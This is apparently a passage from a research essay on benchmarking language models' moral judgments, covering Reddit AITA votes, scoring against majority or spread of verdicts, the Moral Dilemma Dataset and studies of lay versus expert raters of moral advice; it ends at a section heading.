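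This could help explain why most official verdicts clear the poster, but people may also worry about things that few others would condemn. Yudkin and colleagues suggest this happens when people fail to do what a relative or partner expects, since these dilemmas are common on the forum and draw little blame. Choosing between the explanations would require the other party's account, which none of these studies collected.

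Adding voters can't correct a one-sided story, because they all read the same one. Suppose one poster in five leaves out a fact that would reverse the right verdict, such as a sister's promise to cover her brother's rent. A crowd that always judged the story correctly as written would still be wrong about the actual dispute in one case out of five, however many people voted.

The model and the voters judge the same text, and a model usually gets only one side as well, so this doesn't make the vote an unfair standard for a model. But the vote is a poor standard for advice, because a good adviser might ask what the brother would say, and a reply that does so matches neither "at fault" nor "not at fault". Any measure of model leniency that uses these votes as its baseline also inherits whatever leniency the one-sided stories produce.

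### Would other people give the same verdicts?

To find out whether AITA resembles ordinary life, Yudkin and colleagues recruited 510 people who matched the US population on census characteristics. Each described an experience that made them worry they were in the wrong. The researchers sorted the stories into the same 29 types, and a separate group rated how wrong the writers had been.

The types that were common on AITA were generally common in the new sample too, with a correlation of 0.73 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But the most common type on AITA was doing something that another person in the relationship disapproves of, while in the new sample it was causing harm by accident. Still, the overall similarity is good evidence that the forum's dilemmas are not peculiar to Reddit.

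The types that drew more blame on AITA also tended to get harsher ratings in the new sample, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that the public agrees with the forum's verdicts, because the raters judged different stories and the correlation compares averages for whole types. Two groups can agree that lying is generally worse than refusing a favor and still disagree about the sister. A correlation also ignores overall severity. If the public blamed people 20 percentage points more often than the forum for every type, the correlation would be 1, but many individual verdicts would differ.

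A direct test would ask recruited people to judge the same posts. The experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest, because participants gave a first verdict before they saw anything from the forum. Chen and colleagues did not publish how often those verdicts matched the forum's majority, but we can calculate it for the group that saw only the split. In that group, 27.3% of minority judgments, 7.9% of majority judgments and 15.9% of all judgments weakened, so about 59% of the first verdicts must have agreed with the forum's majority.

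By comparison, coin flips would match the majority 50% of the time. Commenters drawn at random from the same threads would match it about 66% of the time, since the minority share in the 135 posts averages 34%. The participants matched the majority somewhat less often than the forum's own members did. They were older on average than the forum's users in the 2019 survey, and they hadn't read any comments before judging, and either difference could explain the gap.

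The researchers chose these posts largely because they were divisive, so agreement on a random set of posts would probably be higher than 59%. The figure is still a useful benchmark for contested dilemmas. A model that gave the same verdicts as these participants would have scored 59% against the forum's majority labels, and that score would not be evidence of poor judgment.

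## Should models be compared with the majority verdict or with the spread of verdicts?

Researchers can score a model against the majority verdict or against the way readers' votes divide, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model answers "not at fault" every time it is given the loan dilemma. It matches the majority verdict in every run, but 38 of the 100 readers blame the sister, so its share of "not at fault" answers is 0.38 too high. A second model gives that answer in 6 runs out of 10. Its share is only 0.02 below the readers' 0.62, but it matches the majority verdict in 60% of runs.

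### Scoring the spread

The simplest measure of the spread is the absolute gap. If *p* is the share of people who say "not at fault" and *q* is the share of model runs that do,

gap = |*p* − *q*|

With more than two verdicts, researchers can use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute gaps for all the verdicts. With two verdicts, it equals the absolute gap for either one.

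Cross-entropy is another measure. It uses soft labels, which means that the vote shares (here 0.62 and 0.38) serve as the target instead of a single verdict. Adding up over the possible verdicts *j*,

cross-entropy = −Σ *p*ⱼ log *q*ⱼ

Lower scores are better. The penalty grows steeply when a model gives almost no probability to a verdict that many people reach. The table applies these measures to the loan dilemma, using natural logarithms.

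| How often the model says "not at fault" | Matches the majority label | Matches a random reader | Absolute gap | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 62% | 0.38 | infinite |
| 9 runs in 10 | 90% | 60% | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| 6 runs in 10 | 60% | 52% | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| 5 runs in 10 | 50% | 50% | 0.12 | 0.69 |

A model that always gives the most popular verdict has the best chance of matching both the majority label and a randomly chosen reader. A test that marks each verdict right or wrong therefore favors such a model, even if the test keeps every reader's vote rather than only the majority label.

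*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a test of models that simulate survey answers, avoids this by scoring the probabilities a model states. It uses log-loss, the cross-entropy measured against one person's answer, and the Brier score, the squared error. Both are proper scoring rules, so a model gets its best average score by stating the true share of people who give each answer.

The absolute gap, however, rewards an accurate spread only when a case has enough votes to show what the spread is. If only one random reader judged the sister, a model that put 100% on "not at fault" would miss by 0.38 on average, and a model that put 60% on it would miss by 0.48.

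### The best score possible

Even a model that gave exactly 0.62 and 0.38 on the loan dilemma would have a cross-entropy of 0.66, not 0. To tell whether a model's score is good, researchers need to know the lowest score possible given how much people disagree.

For Scruples, Lourie and colleagues defined the target as the score of an oracle, an imaginary program that knows the true share of the community behind each label but not the votes actually cast. Most anecdotes have too few votes to reveal those shares, so the researchers estimated the oracle's score. They treated the votes on each anecdote as random draws from its unknown true shares. They then fitted a Dirichlet distribution, a standard formula for how likely different sets of shares are, to the whole collection, which captures how common near-even splits are in general. Combining this distribution with an anecdote's own votes gives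 a range of plausible true shares, and they averaged the oracle's score over that range. In simulations where the true shares were known, their estimates of cross-entropy were off by 0.1% to 1.1%.

On the test anecdotes, with all five labels, the oracle's estimated cross-entropy was 0.742. Giving every label the same probability scores 1.609. The best model tested, a version of the 2019 language model RoBERTa, scored 1.030, about two thirds of the way from 1.609 to the oracle's score.

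An individual person's score would have been a misleading target for models. Measured against the labels with the most votes, people scored 0.490 on F1, well below the oracle's 0.707, because each person gave their own opinion rather than the community's.

Minority votes also proved useful in training. When Lourie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on vote shares instead of majority labels, its cross-entropy on the development set fell from 1.043 to 1.027. It also became better at predicting the majority verdict, with its F1 score rising from 0.278 to 0.346.

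They also dealt with an ambiguity in predicted probabilities. A prediction of 0.5 can mean either that the community is certainly split in half or that it is unanimous, with each verdict equally likely. They changed RoBERTa's final layer so that it predicts a range of possible splits, which is narrow in the first case and wide in the second.

### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* applies the absolute gap to moral advice. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, or 32 per dilemma. The version published in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, differs in a few places from the July 2025 preprint.

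The researchers collected 22,451 AITA posts from the second half of 2024, with 684,360 direct replies. They kept only YTA and NTA verdicts, which excludes readers who blamed everybody or nobody. The other three labels made up 1.4% of comments by their count, compared with 15.8% in Lourie and colleagues' older sample.

They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's typical framing. They did this to stop models from recalling the original thread and, according to the EACL version, to reduce models' tendency to side with the narrator. They then asked GPT-4o-mini three times whether each retelling still resembled an AITA post, and kept the 7.2% that it never flagged.

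The retelling did reduce the bias toward narrators. The researchers measured the gap between models' and commenters' verdicts with KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. On the original posts, the gap was 0.12 when more than 90% of commenters supported the narrator, but above 0.35 when more than 90% opposed the narrator. With the retellings, the gaps were 0.12 and 0.14, respectively.

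The drawback is that people voted on the original posts, while models judged the retellings. In a check with 100 participants, readers of the retellings answered factual questions about the story, such as who the narrator was and what action was in dispute. They picked the most common answer among readers of the originals 86% to 92% of the time, but the questions didn't cover who deserved blame. In one published retelling, a supervisor disciplines her younger sister, a cashier, for breaking a store rule the cashier didn't know about. The prompt asks whether "the main actor's behavior" is acceptable, but the retelling doesn't make clear which sister that is. If a model judges the wrong one, the test counts the mistake as moral disagreement.

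The two versions also disagree on which verdict is more common. The EACL version reports 63% YTA and 27% NTA, and the preprint reports the reverse. Other counts of the forum show more NTA than YTA, as the preprint does. The percentages add up to 90% in both versions, even though only two labels remain.

Ten models, all now old, judged each dilemma as many times as people had. At temperature 1, which lets answers vary from run to run, the best single models, which came from OpenAI, had an average gap of about 0.25. A panel that pooled answers from different models had a gap of 0.22. An appendix lists a gap of 0.23 for OpenAI's o1, so the panel's lead over the best single model may be only about 0.01. At temperature 0, where answers hardly vary, the panel's gap was 0.29 and the single models' gaps ranged from 0.29 to 0.41.

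The gaps were small when nearly everyone agreed. They rose to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.30 for the panel when people were almost evenly split, because models often gave the same verdict in most runs. According to the preprint, this verdict was usually "acceptable", but the EACL version doesn't include this detail.

By these figures, the best single models came about as close to the human spread overall as a program that reported a 50–50 split for every dilemma without reading it. The dilemmas are spread almost evenly over the consensus levels, with 323 or 324 in each band from 0.5–0.6 up to 0.9–1.0. The 50–50 program would miss by about 0.05 in the most divided band and 0.45 in the most united one, for an average of 0.25. A program that always gave the majority verdict would also average 0.25, but it would miss by 0.45 in the most divided band and 0.05 in the most united one.

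We'd also expect the rise near an even split from any model that gives firm answers, however good its judgment, so it doesn't show that models understand hard cases less well. Other studies also find that models give firm answers where people disagree. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) finds that models deciding kidney allocation can appear aligned with people in clear cases but diverge sharply from them in contested ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a replication of the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models favored the same options as most people but chose them almost every time, while people chose them less consistently.

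The models also drew on a narrower range of reasons than people did. The *Pluralistic Moral Gap* study grouped 3,783 expressions of value from the human and model explanations into 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2%. Nine values appeared on both lists, so the difference lies mostly in how heavily models rely on them. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The study compared dozens of different people with repeated runs of the same few models, so some narrowing was to be expected.

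### The gap that chance produces

Even a perfect copy of the community wouldn't have a gap of 0. Suppose that readers in general divide evenly on a case, and that researchers ask two separate groups of 32. The share in each group has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 32), or 0.088. The difference between the two shares has a standard deviation √2 times as large, 0.125. The average size of that difference is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, or 0.10. More generally, for two groups of *n* people,

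average gap ≈ 2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / (π*n*))

The noise floor is the gap that remains when the two groups differ only by chance. It shrinks as people agree more, and is about 0.04 for a case that divides people 95 to 5. It averages about 0.08 across the Moral Dilemma Dataset's consensus levels. The panel's gap of 0.22 should be compared with 0.08, not with 0.

Two groups of people judging the same post will differ less by chance when each group is larger. The 135 posts in Chen and colleagues' MoralMoments collection have 406 verdicts each on average, and the verdict shares of two groups of that size would differ by only about 0.03 on an evenly split case.

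Chance can also flip a majority label, even in samples larger than three or eight readers. If 52% of the community would clear a poster, a sample of 32 readers will still have a majority against the poster about a third of the time, but the absolute gap would barely change.

### Steering models toward the human spread

The researchers developed a prompting method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, to bring models closer to the human spread. It starts from how often each of the 60 values appears in people's explanations, and adjusts these frequencies for the dilemma's topic by drawing from a Dirichlet distribution. For each run, it samples a separate value profile, such as three values with weights that add up to 1, and prompts the model to judge the dilemma by that profile. One run on the loan dilemma might put most weight on family, and another on responsibility. The profiles don't contain the human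 verdicts, so a model could keep its verdict and change only its reasons.

The verdicts changed too. The average gap fell from 0.22 for the panel to 0.08, and near an even split it fell from 0.31 to 0.05. The ten most common values made up 51.3% of mentions, down from 81.6%. Profiles built from six broad moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, did not reduce the gap, which suggests that the specific values matter and that varying the prompt is not enough.

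The average gap of 0.08 is roughly the noise floor, but it overstates how well the method would do on new dilemmas. The method has a setting for how closely each topic follows the overall frequencies, and the researchers chose the best of five values using the same dilemmas they used for scoring. The other four values gave gaps of 0.12 to 0.18. On 300 new dilemmas, the gap fell from 0.24 to 0.11, which is a fairer estimate and still a large improvement.

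The score of 0.05 on dilemmas with a nearly even split is harder to interpret, because it is lower than chance would normally allow for two separate groups of 32 readers. A program that always reported 50–50 would also score about 0.05 on those dilemmas. The score shows that the method made models less one-sided, but not that it can predict how people will divide on a particular dilemma.

### Ways to get a split from a model

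Researchers can get a distribution of answers by running a model repeatedly, reading the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer, having it answer as different people, pooling several models, or asking a model to estimate how people would divide. The choice of method can determine whether a model looks better or worse than a guess that splits evenly among the possible answers.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested how closely models could match the spread of human answers to opinion surveys and ratings of books. When GPT-4 stated the split directly, its average total variation distance from the human answers was 0.229. The distance was 0.278 when it wrote out a sequence of 30 simulated answers, and 0.550 when the researchers used its internal answer probabilities. Giving every option equal probability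 produced a distance of 0.363. Even when the prompt stated how often a biased coin lands heads, the models' internal probabilities did not match that rate, though their stated estimates and written sequences came much closer.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared models' stated estimates of the human split with the split across ten repeated runs, using 120 setups. The tasks were detecting hate speech, classifying emotions and rating chatbot replies. On the items that divided people most, stated estimates were closer to the human split in 98.3% of the setups. Repeated runs were usually better at finding the majority label. The test's design partly explains these results, because the prompt for the repeated runs asked for the most likely human label. A model that could perfectly estimate a 62–38 split in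 favor of "not at fault" should give that answer in every run.

Ni and colleagues also measured whether a model's predicted disagreement rises and falls with actual disagreement among people. This measure is useful for flagging contested cases, but it doesn't test whether the model predicts the right majority verdict. A model that predicted that 38% would clear the sister would get the amount of disagreement exactly right but the majority verdict wrong.

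Training also affects these estimates. On the most divisive items, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers beat models trained on human feedback in only 9 of 50 comparisons. In a small sample, the reasoning models' explanations mostly treated all annotators as applying the guidelines the same way. Prompting the models trained on human feedback to reason step by step usually improved their estimates, so the kind of training may matter more than reasoning itself. Small models trained on thousands of human labels often did better than the large models.

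Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers and choices. Their score is

100 × (1 − model's distance from people / an even guess's distance from people)

so an even guess gets 0 and a perfect match gets 100. To avoid dividing by zero when people split evenly, they use the average distance of an even guess across each dataset. The best model scored 40.8, and the models did worse on the Moral Machine dilemmas than on ordinary survey questions. By the same formula, the panel's gap of 0.22 on the Moral Dilemma Dataset would score about 12, and a gap of 0.25 would score 0.

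Hu and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, improves predictions when people mostly agree and worsens them when people are most divided. For a question with two answers, the benefit disappears at a split of roughly 76 to 24. The loan dilemma is more evenly split than that, so it falls in the range where tuning worsens predictions. However, the study used internal probabilities for raw models and stated estimates for assistants, which may explain some of the difference.

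Giving models personas has had mixed results. In the Moral Dilemma Dataset, models that answered as forum users of a given age and gender had a gap of 0.29, and those that used profiles inferred from users' Reddit activity had a gap of 0.27. Neither group did better than the OpenAI models without personas. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) finds that answers from models with personas correlate with people's average answers (0.774 across 133 questions) but miss the spread in three of four datasets. However, *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) finds that personas bring survey answers closer to the human distribution, and that detailed personas do better than the baseline on most measures. Age and gender may be too little information to predict how someone would judge the sister.

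A panel's split of verdicts depends on who is on it. In the first round of *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, GPT answered NTA on 79% to 85% of the dilemmas, Claude on about 55% and Gemini on about 51%. A panel with one of each would average about 63% NTA. Replacing GPT with a second Gemini would lower that to about 53%, even if people's opinions of the dilemmas stayed the same.

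Panels of models can also be unanimous on questions that divide people. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models all agreed on 79 of 100 moral scenarios. Disagreement between models is still some evidence that people disagree too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that models disagree more on texts that also divide people, though its evidence comes from text classification, not moral advice.

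### When majorities contradict each other

Majority answers to linked questions can contradict each other, as they did in the earlier example with three readers. Philosophers call this problem the discursive dilemma. It also affects scoring, because majority labels can reward a model for contradicting itself. Suppose all 100 readers agree that the sister is at fault if and only if two claims are true: her brother has no other way to pay the rent, and a sister owes help in such an emergency. They disagree about whether those claims are true.

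| Readers | He has no other way to pay | A sister owes such help | She is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | Yes | No | No |
| 30 | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes (68) | Yes (68) | No (62) |

A model that reasons consistently can match at most two of the three majority labels, and one that contradicts itself can match all three.

Keeping the spread for each question doesn't solve this. A model could match the spread on all three questions by saying "yes" in 68%, 68% and 38% of runs. But if it answered each question independently, it would contradict itself in about half of its runs. A test would have to compare whole sets of answers, in this case the groups of 38, 30, 30 and 2. The Moral Dilemma Dataset measures verdicts and values separately, so a model could match both without connecting them the way people do.

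### An adviser is not a pollster

The main objection to matching the spread is that a person who asks for advice wants an answer to her own question, not a random draw from public opinion. Suppose 100 women in the sister's position ask the same model. If its runs match the readers' spread exactly, its gap will be 0, but about 62 of the women will get the answer that they did nothing wrong and about 38 that they did something wrong. They all did the same thing, so only chance decides which answer each woman gets, and none of them learns that people disagree.

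A better adviser could tell all 100 users that most people would find them not at fault but a large minority would disagree, and explain why. But if a grader kept only the verdict each reply leaned toward, it would record "not at fault" 100 times and a gap of 0.38. The preprint of *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* acknowledges that its test assumes a question is asked repeatedly, while users often get only one reply.

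The EACL version tests an alternative that merges several value profiles into one answer covering a range of reasonable views. Each of 100 participants saw five dilemmas, each with a merged answer and an ordinary one. Participants rated the merged answers 0.35 points higher on a seven-point scale for reflecting several perspectives, and about the same for clarity and usefulness.

People preferred the merged answer in 51.6% of comparisons, or about 258 out of 500. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* reports this result as statistically significant, but if people had chosen by coin flip, a result at least that far from even would occur almost half the time. The experiment shows that one answer can convey more of the disagreement without becoming harder to follow, but it doesn't show that people like that answer better.

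There is still a good reason to care about the spread. If a popular model tells everyone in the sister's position that she was right, many conversations will leave out the reasons the 38 gave. Random verdicts wouldn't fix this, because each woman would still hear only one side. An answer that explains the disagreement would, but it can still influence her by how confident it makes each side sound. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, just seeing the split weakened some people's judgments, but the judgments of those in the minority were less likely to weaken when their side sounded at least as certain as the majority.

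An adviser that told the sister she was right because 62% of a forum said so would confuse prediction with judgment. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports similar criticism of an early model whose developers trained it on a narrow group's moral judgments and presented it as a possible source of moral judgment.

The spread is therefore most useful for testing whether a model can tell which cases are contested. Researchers should ask the model to estimate the split and compare its estimate with a large number of votes, since its verdicts across runs may not reflect what it can estimate. They need to examine the reply separately, because a model that correctly estimates a 62 to 38 split may still tell the sister flatly that she did nothing wrong.

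## Can lay readers tell good moral advice from bad?

A community vote can score only the verdict in a reply. To score the reasons and advice too, researchers can ask people which of two replies to the same dilemma is better. A reader who thinks the sister was wrong to refuse her brother can still prefer a careful reply that clears her to a careless one that blames her. Most raters in these studies are lay annotators, so their ratings are a good standard only if people without training in ethics can recognize good moral advice.

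### The moral Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, a computer passes if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a moral version in 2000, in which judges read moral discourse and try to identify the machine. A machine could fail this version by reasoning better than people do, because judges could use the difference to identify it. They therefore also proposed a comparative version, in which judges say which answers are more moral and the machine passes if its answers do at least as well as the person's.

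Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran both versions with OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. A representative sample of 299 US adults completed the survey, and the analysis covers the 286 who passed its checks. They read ten pairs of short explanations of why an act was or wasn't wrong, with one in each pair written by GPT-4 and the other by a student. They compared the explanations on ten qualities without knowing that a computer had written any of them. On average, GPT-4 won about three more pairs than the students on intelligence, two more on agreement and one more on virtue, and they tied on compassion.

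The paper calls the overall effect large, but its statistic mostly reflects how consistently raters leaned toward GPT-4. The typical lean was only about one and a half pairs out of ten. The students had some advantage because trained raters had picked the best explanations from a class of 68, while GPT-4's were its first attempts.

Participants then learned that a computer had written one explanation in each pair, and 80% of them identified the computer's explanation in more than half the pairs. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test and failed the original one. But few of the acts were real dilemmas. One was robbing a man at gunpoint and another was wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, so the raters were mostly comparing explanations rather than advice about a hard choice.

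In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared a model's moral advice with an expert's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 US adults first rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other participants, and preferred the model's by a small margin. In the second study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They found GPT-4o's advice "slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful, and correct" than Appiah's (*Scientific Reports*), and no more or less nuanced.

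A headline about outperforming experts suggests a much wider gap than "slightly" does. The gap was also narrow in another study of the same column, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), where people who didn't know the sources chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 53.7% of the time.

The models in these studies date from 2023 (GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4) and 2024 (GPT-4o), so the results are weak evidence of how current models would do. But the doubts about the raters apply to ratings of any model.

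### Five questions about each answer

Kilov and colleagues had raters judge each part of an answer separately. Six models and 22 lay people first responded to short moral stories. For each story, they listed up to five morally relevant features, gave them weights that added up to 100, explained why each mattered, recommended an action and said what else they would want to know. For the loan, someone might give 60 points to the holiday and 40 to the unpaid rent. Then 590 lay raters compared pairs of answers and said which did better on each part.

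The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry method. If β*ᵢ* and β*ⱼ* are the scores of two sources, the probability that a rater prefers the answer from source *i* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(β*ⱼ* − β*ᵢ*))

Lay answers are the baseline, with a score of 0, so a source with a positive score usually beats them. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, which means it would beat a lay answer about 58% of the time.

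The 12 vignettes in this first experiment came from published collections. For a second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 unpublished ones, with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail. In one, a man must decide whether to switch off his grandmother's life support, and the text mentions that her hair is blue. Professional philosophers also wrote answers, and 586 new people rated the answers. The table shows how many of the six models had scores that differed significantly from those of lay answers.

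| What raters compared | Published vignettes: better than lay answers | New vignettes: better | New vignettes: worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Weighing them | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Giving reasons for them | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaching a clear conclusion | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spotting missing information | 4 | 1 | 0 |

No model did significantly worse than lay answers on the published vignettes, but several did on the new ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for identifying relevant features was 0.14 in the first experiment and −0.35 in the second, so its chance of beating a lay answer fell from 53% to 41%.

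Kilov and colleagues conclude that ordinary vignettes make models look better than they are, because the writer has already picked out what matters. The results fit this explanation, since the models' scores fell mainly on finding and weighing the relevant features. But other differences between the experiments could also have affected the scores. The second experiment removed the chance that models had seen the stories in training, and it used new lay answers and mostly British raters, whereas most of the first raters had lived in the US and Canada. Each experiment's lay answers set its score of 0, so a better second set would lower every model's score.

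In the first experiment, the researchers also chose the lay answer they considered best from the four to six written for each vignette, favoring extensive and persuasive justifications. That answer is harder to beat than an average person's, which makes the models' results on the published vignettes more impressive.

Raters agreed with one another only moderately. On average, 72% of them sided with the majority on each comparison in the first experiment and 73% in the second. Coin flips would put 64% on the majority side, because only about nine people judged each comparison. From the published averages and their spread, we estimate that two raters shown the same pair picked the same winner about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some disagreement is expected, because many of the answers were probably about equally good. The raters share some standard, but a single rater's choice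 is weak evidence of which answer is better.

### Do ethicists have no edge, or do raters miss it?

Lay raters didn't score the philosophers' answers significantly higher than the lay answers on any of the five questions. The philosophers' highest score was 0.10, for reaching clear conclusions, which corresponds to winning 52.5% of the time.

Perhaps ethicists have no advantage on everyday cases. Their training may help them defend a theory or find a contradiction, but not see what a sister owes her brother, and most adults have decades of practice with their own families. Alternatively, the philosophers' answers may have been better in ways that lay raters couldn't see. Someone who has never noticed the difference between punishing the brother and declining to trust him again may give no credit to an answer that depends on it.

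We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, and there may be a real difference that it didn't detect. The researchers chose the best of about five lay answers per vignette but the best of only three by philosophers, which gives the lay side a small advantage even if both groups are equally able. The fixed form also left little room for a long argument. Finally, the margin of error is wide enough that philosophers could have a modest edge, winning perhaps 56% of the time.

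A better design would have lay people and ethicists rate the same answers without knowing who wrote them. If neither group preferred the philosophers' answers, that would be good evidence that philosophers give no better advice on such cases. If only the ethicists preferred them, lay raters might be missing something, or ethicists might simply like answers that sound like their own. To make the latter less likely, a model could rewrite every answer in the same style and at the same length, much as Kilov and colleagues suggest for future work.

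Researchers could also plant flaws that anyone would accept as flaws once pointed out. One reply to the sister might recommend a repayment plan that the brother plainly can't afford, and another might contradict itself. Researchers could then measure who notices bad advice without having to decide the right answer to the dilemma. Explaining each flaw afterward and asking for a second rating would show whether lay raters had overlooked it or had seen it and didn't care.

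The pilot study by Meincke and colleagues uses part of this design. They recruited 100 lay people, 69 MBA students and 18 experts in ethical decision-making (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), and 17 of the experts responded. All participants judged advice on 20 dilemmas by Appiah and GPT-4 without knowing the source. GPT-4 had an example of Appiah's writing to imitate. When participants had to choose, lay people picked GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time, the experts 55.5% and the students 51.3%.

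The experts therefore didn't see Appiah's advice as clearly better in a way that lay people had missed. But only 11 experts made these choices, and the margin of error for their preference runs from about 34% to 75%, which would fit a strong preference for either side. The pilot also compared a philosopher with a model, not with lay advisers, so it doesn't settle whether training in ethics improves advice.

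### How labels, length and wording change ratings

If raters respond only to the quality of advice, telling them who wrote it shouldn't change their ratings. In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues randomly assigned 642 lay participants to three versions of the comparison between GPT-4 and Appiah.

| What participants saw | Share of choices for the model |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only, with a choice between a human expert and an AI as adviser | 27.4% |
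| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

Naming the sources lowered the model's share by about seven percentage points, although the advice was the same. People also rated Appiah's advice 0.28 points more useful than GPT-4's on a seven-point scale when they knew the sources, but about equally useful when they didn't. The larger jump from 27.4% to 46.8% is harder to interpret, because the question changed from which adviser people would prefer to which advice was more useful.

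The low first figure fits other evidence that people distrust AI moral advisers. *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* found in four studies with 2,604 participants that even people who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with the AI more in future than with a human adviser.

Hiding the source may not remove this bias, because raters can guess it. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) had 230 people read moral and nonmoral judgments by humans and by old GPT-3.5 models, guess the source and say whether they agreed. People agreed less with judgments they believed came from AI, whatever the true source. But the disagreement could have come first, since someone who dislikes an answer may conclude that a machine wrote it. Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by randomizing who saw the sources.

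Length is another likely influence. *Tips From the Top*, a series of studies with 8,693 participants, used a game, so researchers could measure whether advice had helped. Advice from the best players helped no more than advice from others, but people believed it had helped more. The best players had given more advice, and people apparently mistook quantity for quality. If people misjudge advice when there is a score to check it against, they may well misjudge moral advice too, though skill at a game is very different from family duty.

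Readers may have made the same mistake in several of the moral comparisons. Aharoni and colleagues limited GPT-4 to 600 characters, but its explanations were still about 25% longer than the students' on average. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published response to their study, argues that style explains the model's higher ratings. In the study by Dillion and colleagues, GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, and The Decoder reports that this could explain part of its lead.

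None of this shows what would happen if only the style changed. The rewriting experiment by Isley and colleagues comes closer, because the reworded forum comments kept the same conclusions and people still rated them higher. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that human advice could compete with AI advice after a model revised it. But the model looked for gaps and filled them, so it may have improved the content too.

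Garcia and colleagues found some evidence against a strong effect of style. Length and typos influenced whether people thought a human had written a text, but didn't predict whether they agreed with it. Agreement is different from a quality rating, though, because a reader can agree that the sister did nothing wrong and still think a two-line reply full of typos is poor advice.

People may also accept advice without giving much weight to its reasons. *Justification optional* describes an experiment in which 1,269 people received advice on a moral dilemma, with or without an argument. In one version, shown in the preprint *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), ChatGPT advises against sacrificing one life to save five. People accepted advice with an argument no more readily than advice without one, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a human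 moral adviser. They may have already known the standard arguments, but the result still means that acceptance of advice is a poor measure of how well it is argued.

### Must good advice persuade?

A defender of lay ratings can reply that advice is for the person who asked. If the sister finds a reply cold or confusing, she will ignore it, even if a philosopher rates it highly. Kumar and colleagues favor human raters for this reason, arguing that automated scoring can miss the perceptions that determine whether people understand, absorb and follow advice. Their raters had experience giving advice, for example as teachers, fitness coaches or counselors, and judged replies to posts on a self-discipline forum. The raters ranked GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the top-voted human replies, and GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5.

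The reply is partly right. Lay readers can judge well whether advice is clear and respectful, and an ethicist has no special authority on either. But the raters in these studies are not involved in the dilemma. They don't have to live with the brother afterward, and they may like advice that the sister would find useless.

High ratings also don't guarantee that advice changes what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Those who talked to ChatGPT rated the advice much more highly than those who talked to another participant. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one advised by ChatGPT would have given the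 higher rating about 74% of the time. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

ChatGPT wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers, so this was not a blind comparison of equally full replies. ChatGPT also affirmed people's plans more often, which people tend to like. When they named an amount, the two kinds of adviser recommended almost the same average donation, £36.70 and £35.90, so people could have followed both equally and given similar sums. Maier and colleagues therefore show only that a large gap in ratings can exist without a detectable gap in behavior, not that better-liked advice has no influence.

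Even if ratings did predict which advice people would follow, that would be useful only when the advice was good. Suppose two replies both tell the sister to expose her brother to the whole family, and one is much more convincing. The more convincing reply is likely to do more harm, but a rater who doesn't see what is wrong with the plan will score it higher.

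## Can trained ethicists set the standard?

A trained ethicist may notice a flaw that lay raters miss in a convincing plan. But ethicists are a better reference standard only if their training improves the judgments researchers want to collect, and if researchers have a way to proceed when two ethicists disagree.

### The case for moral expertise

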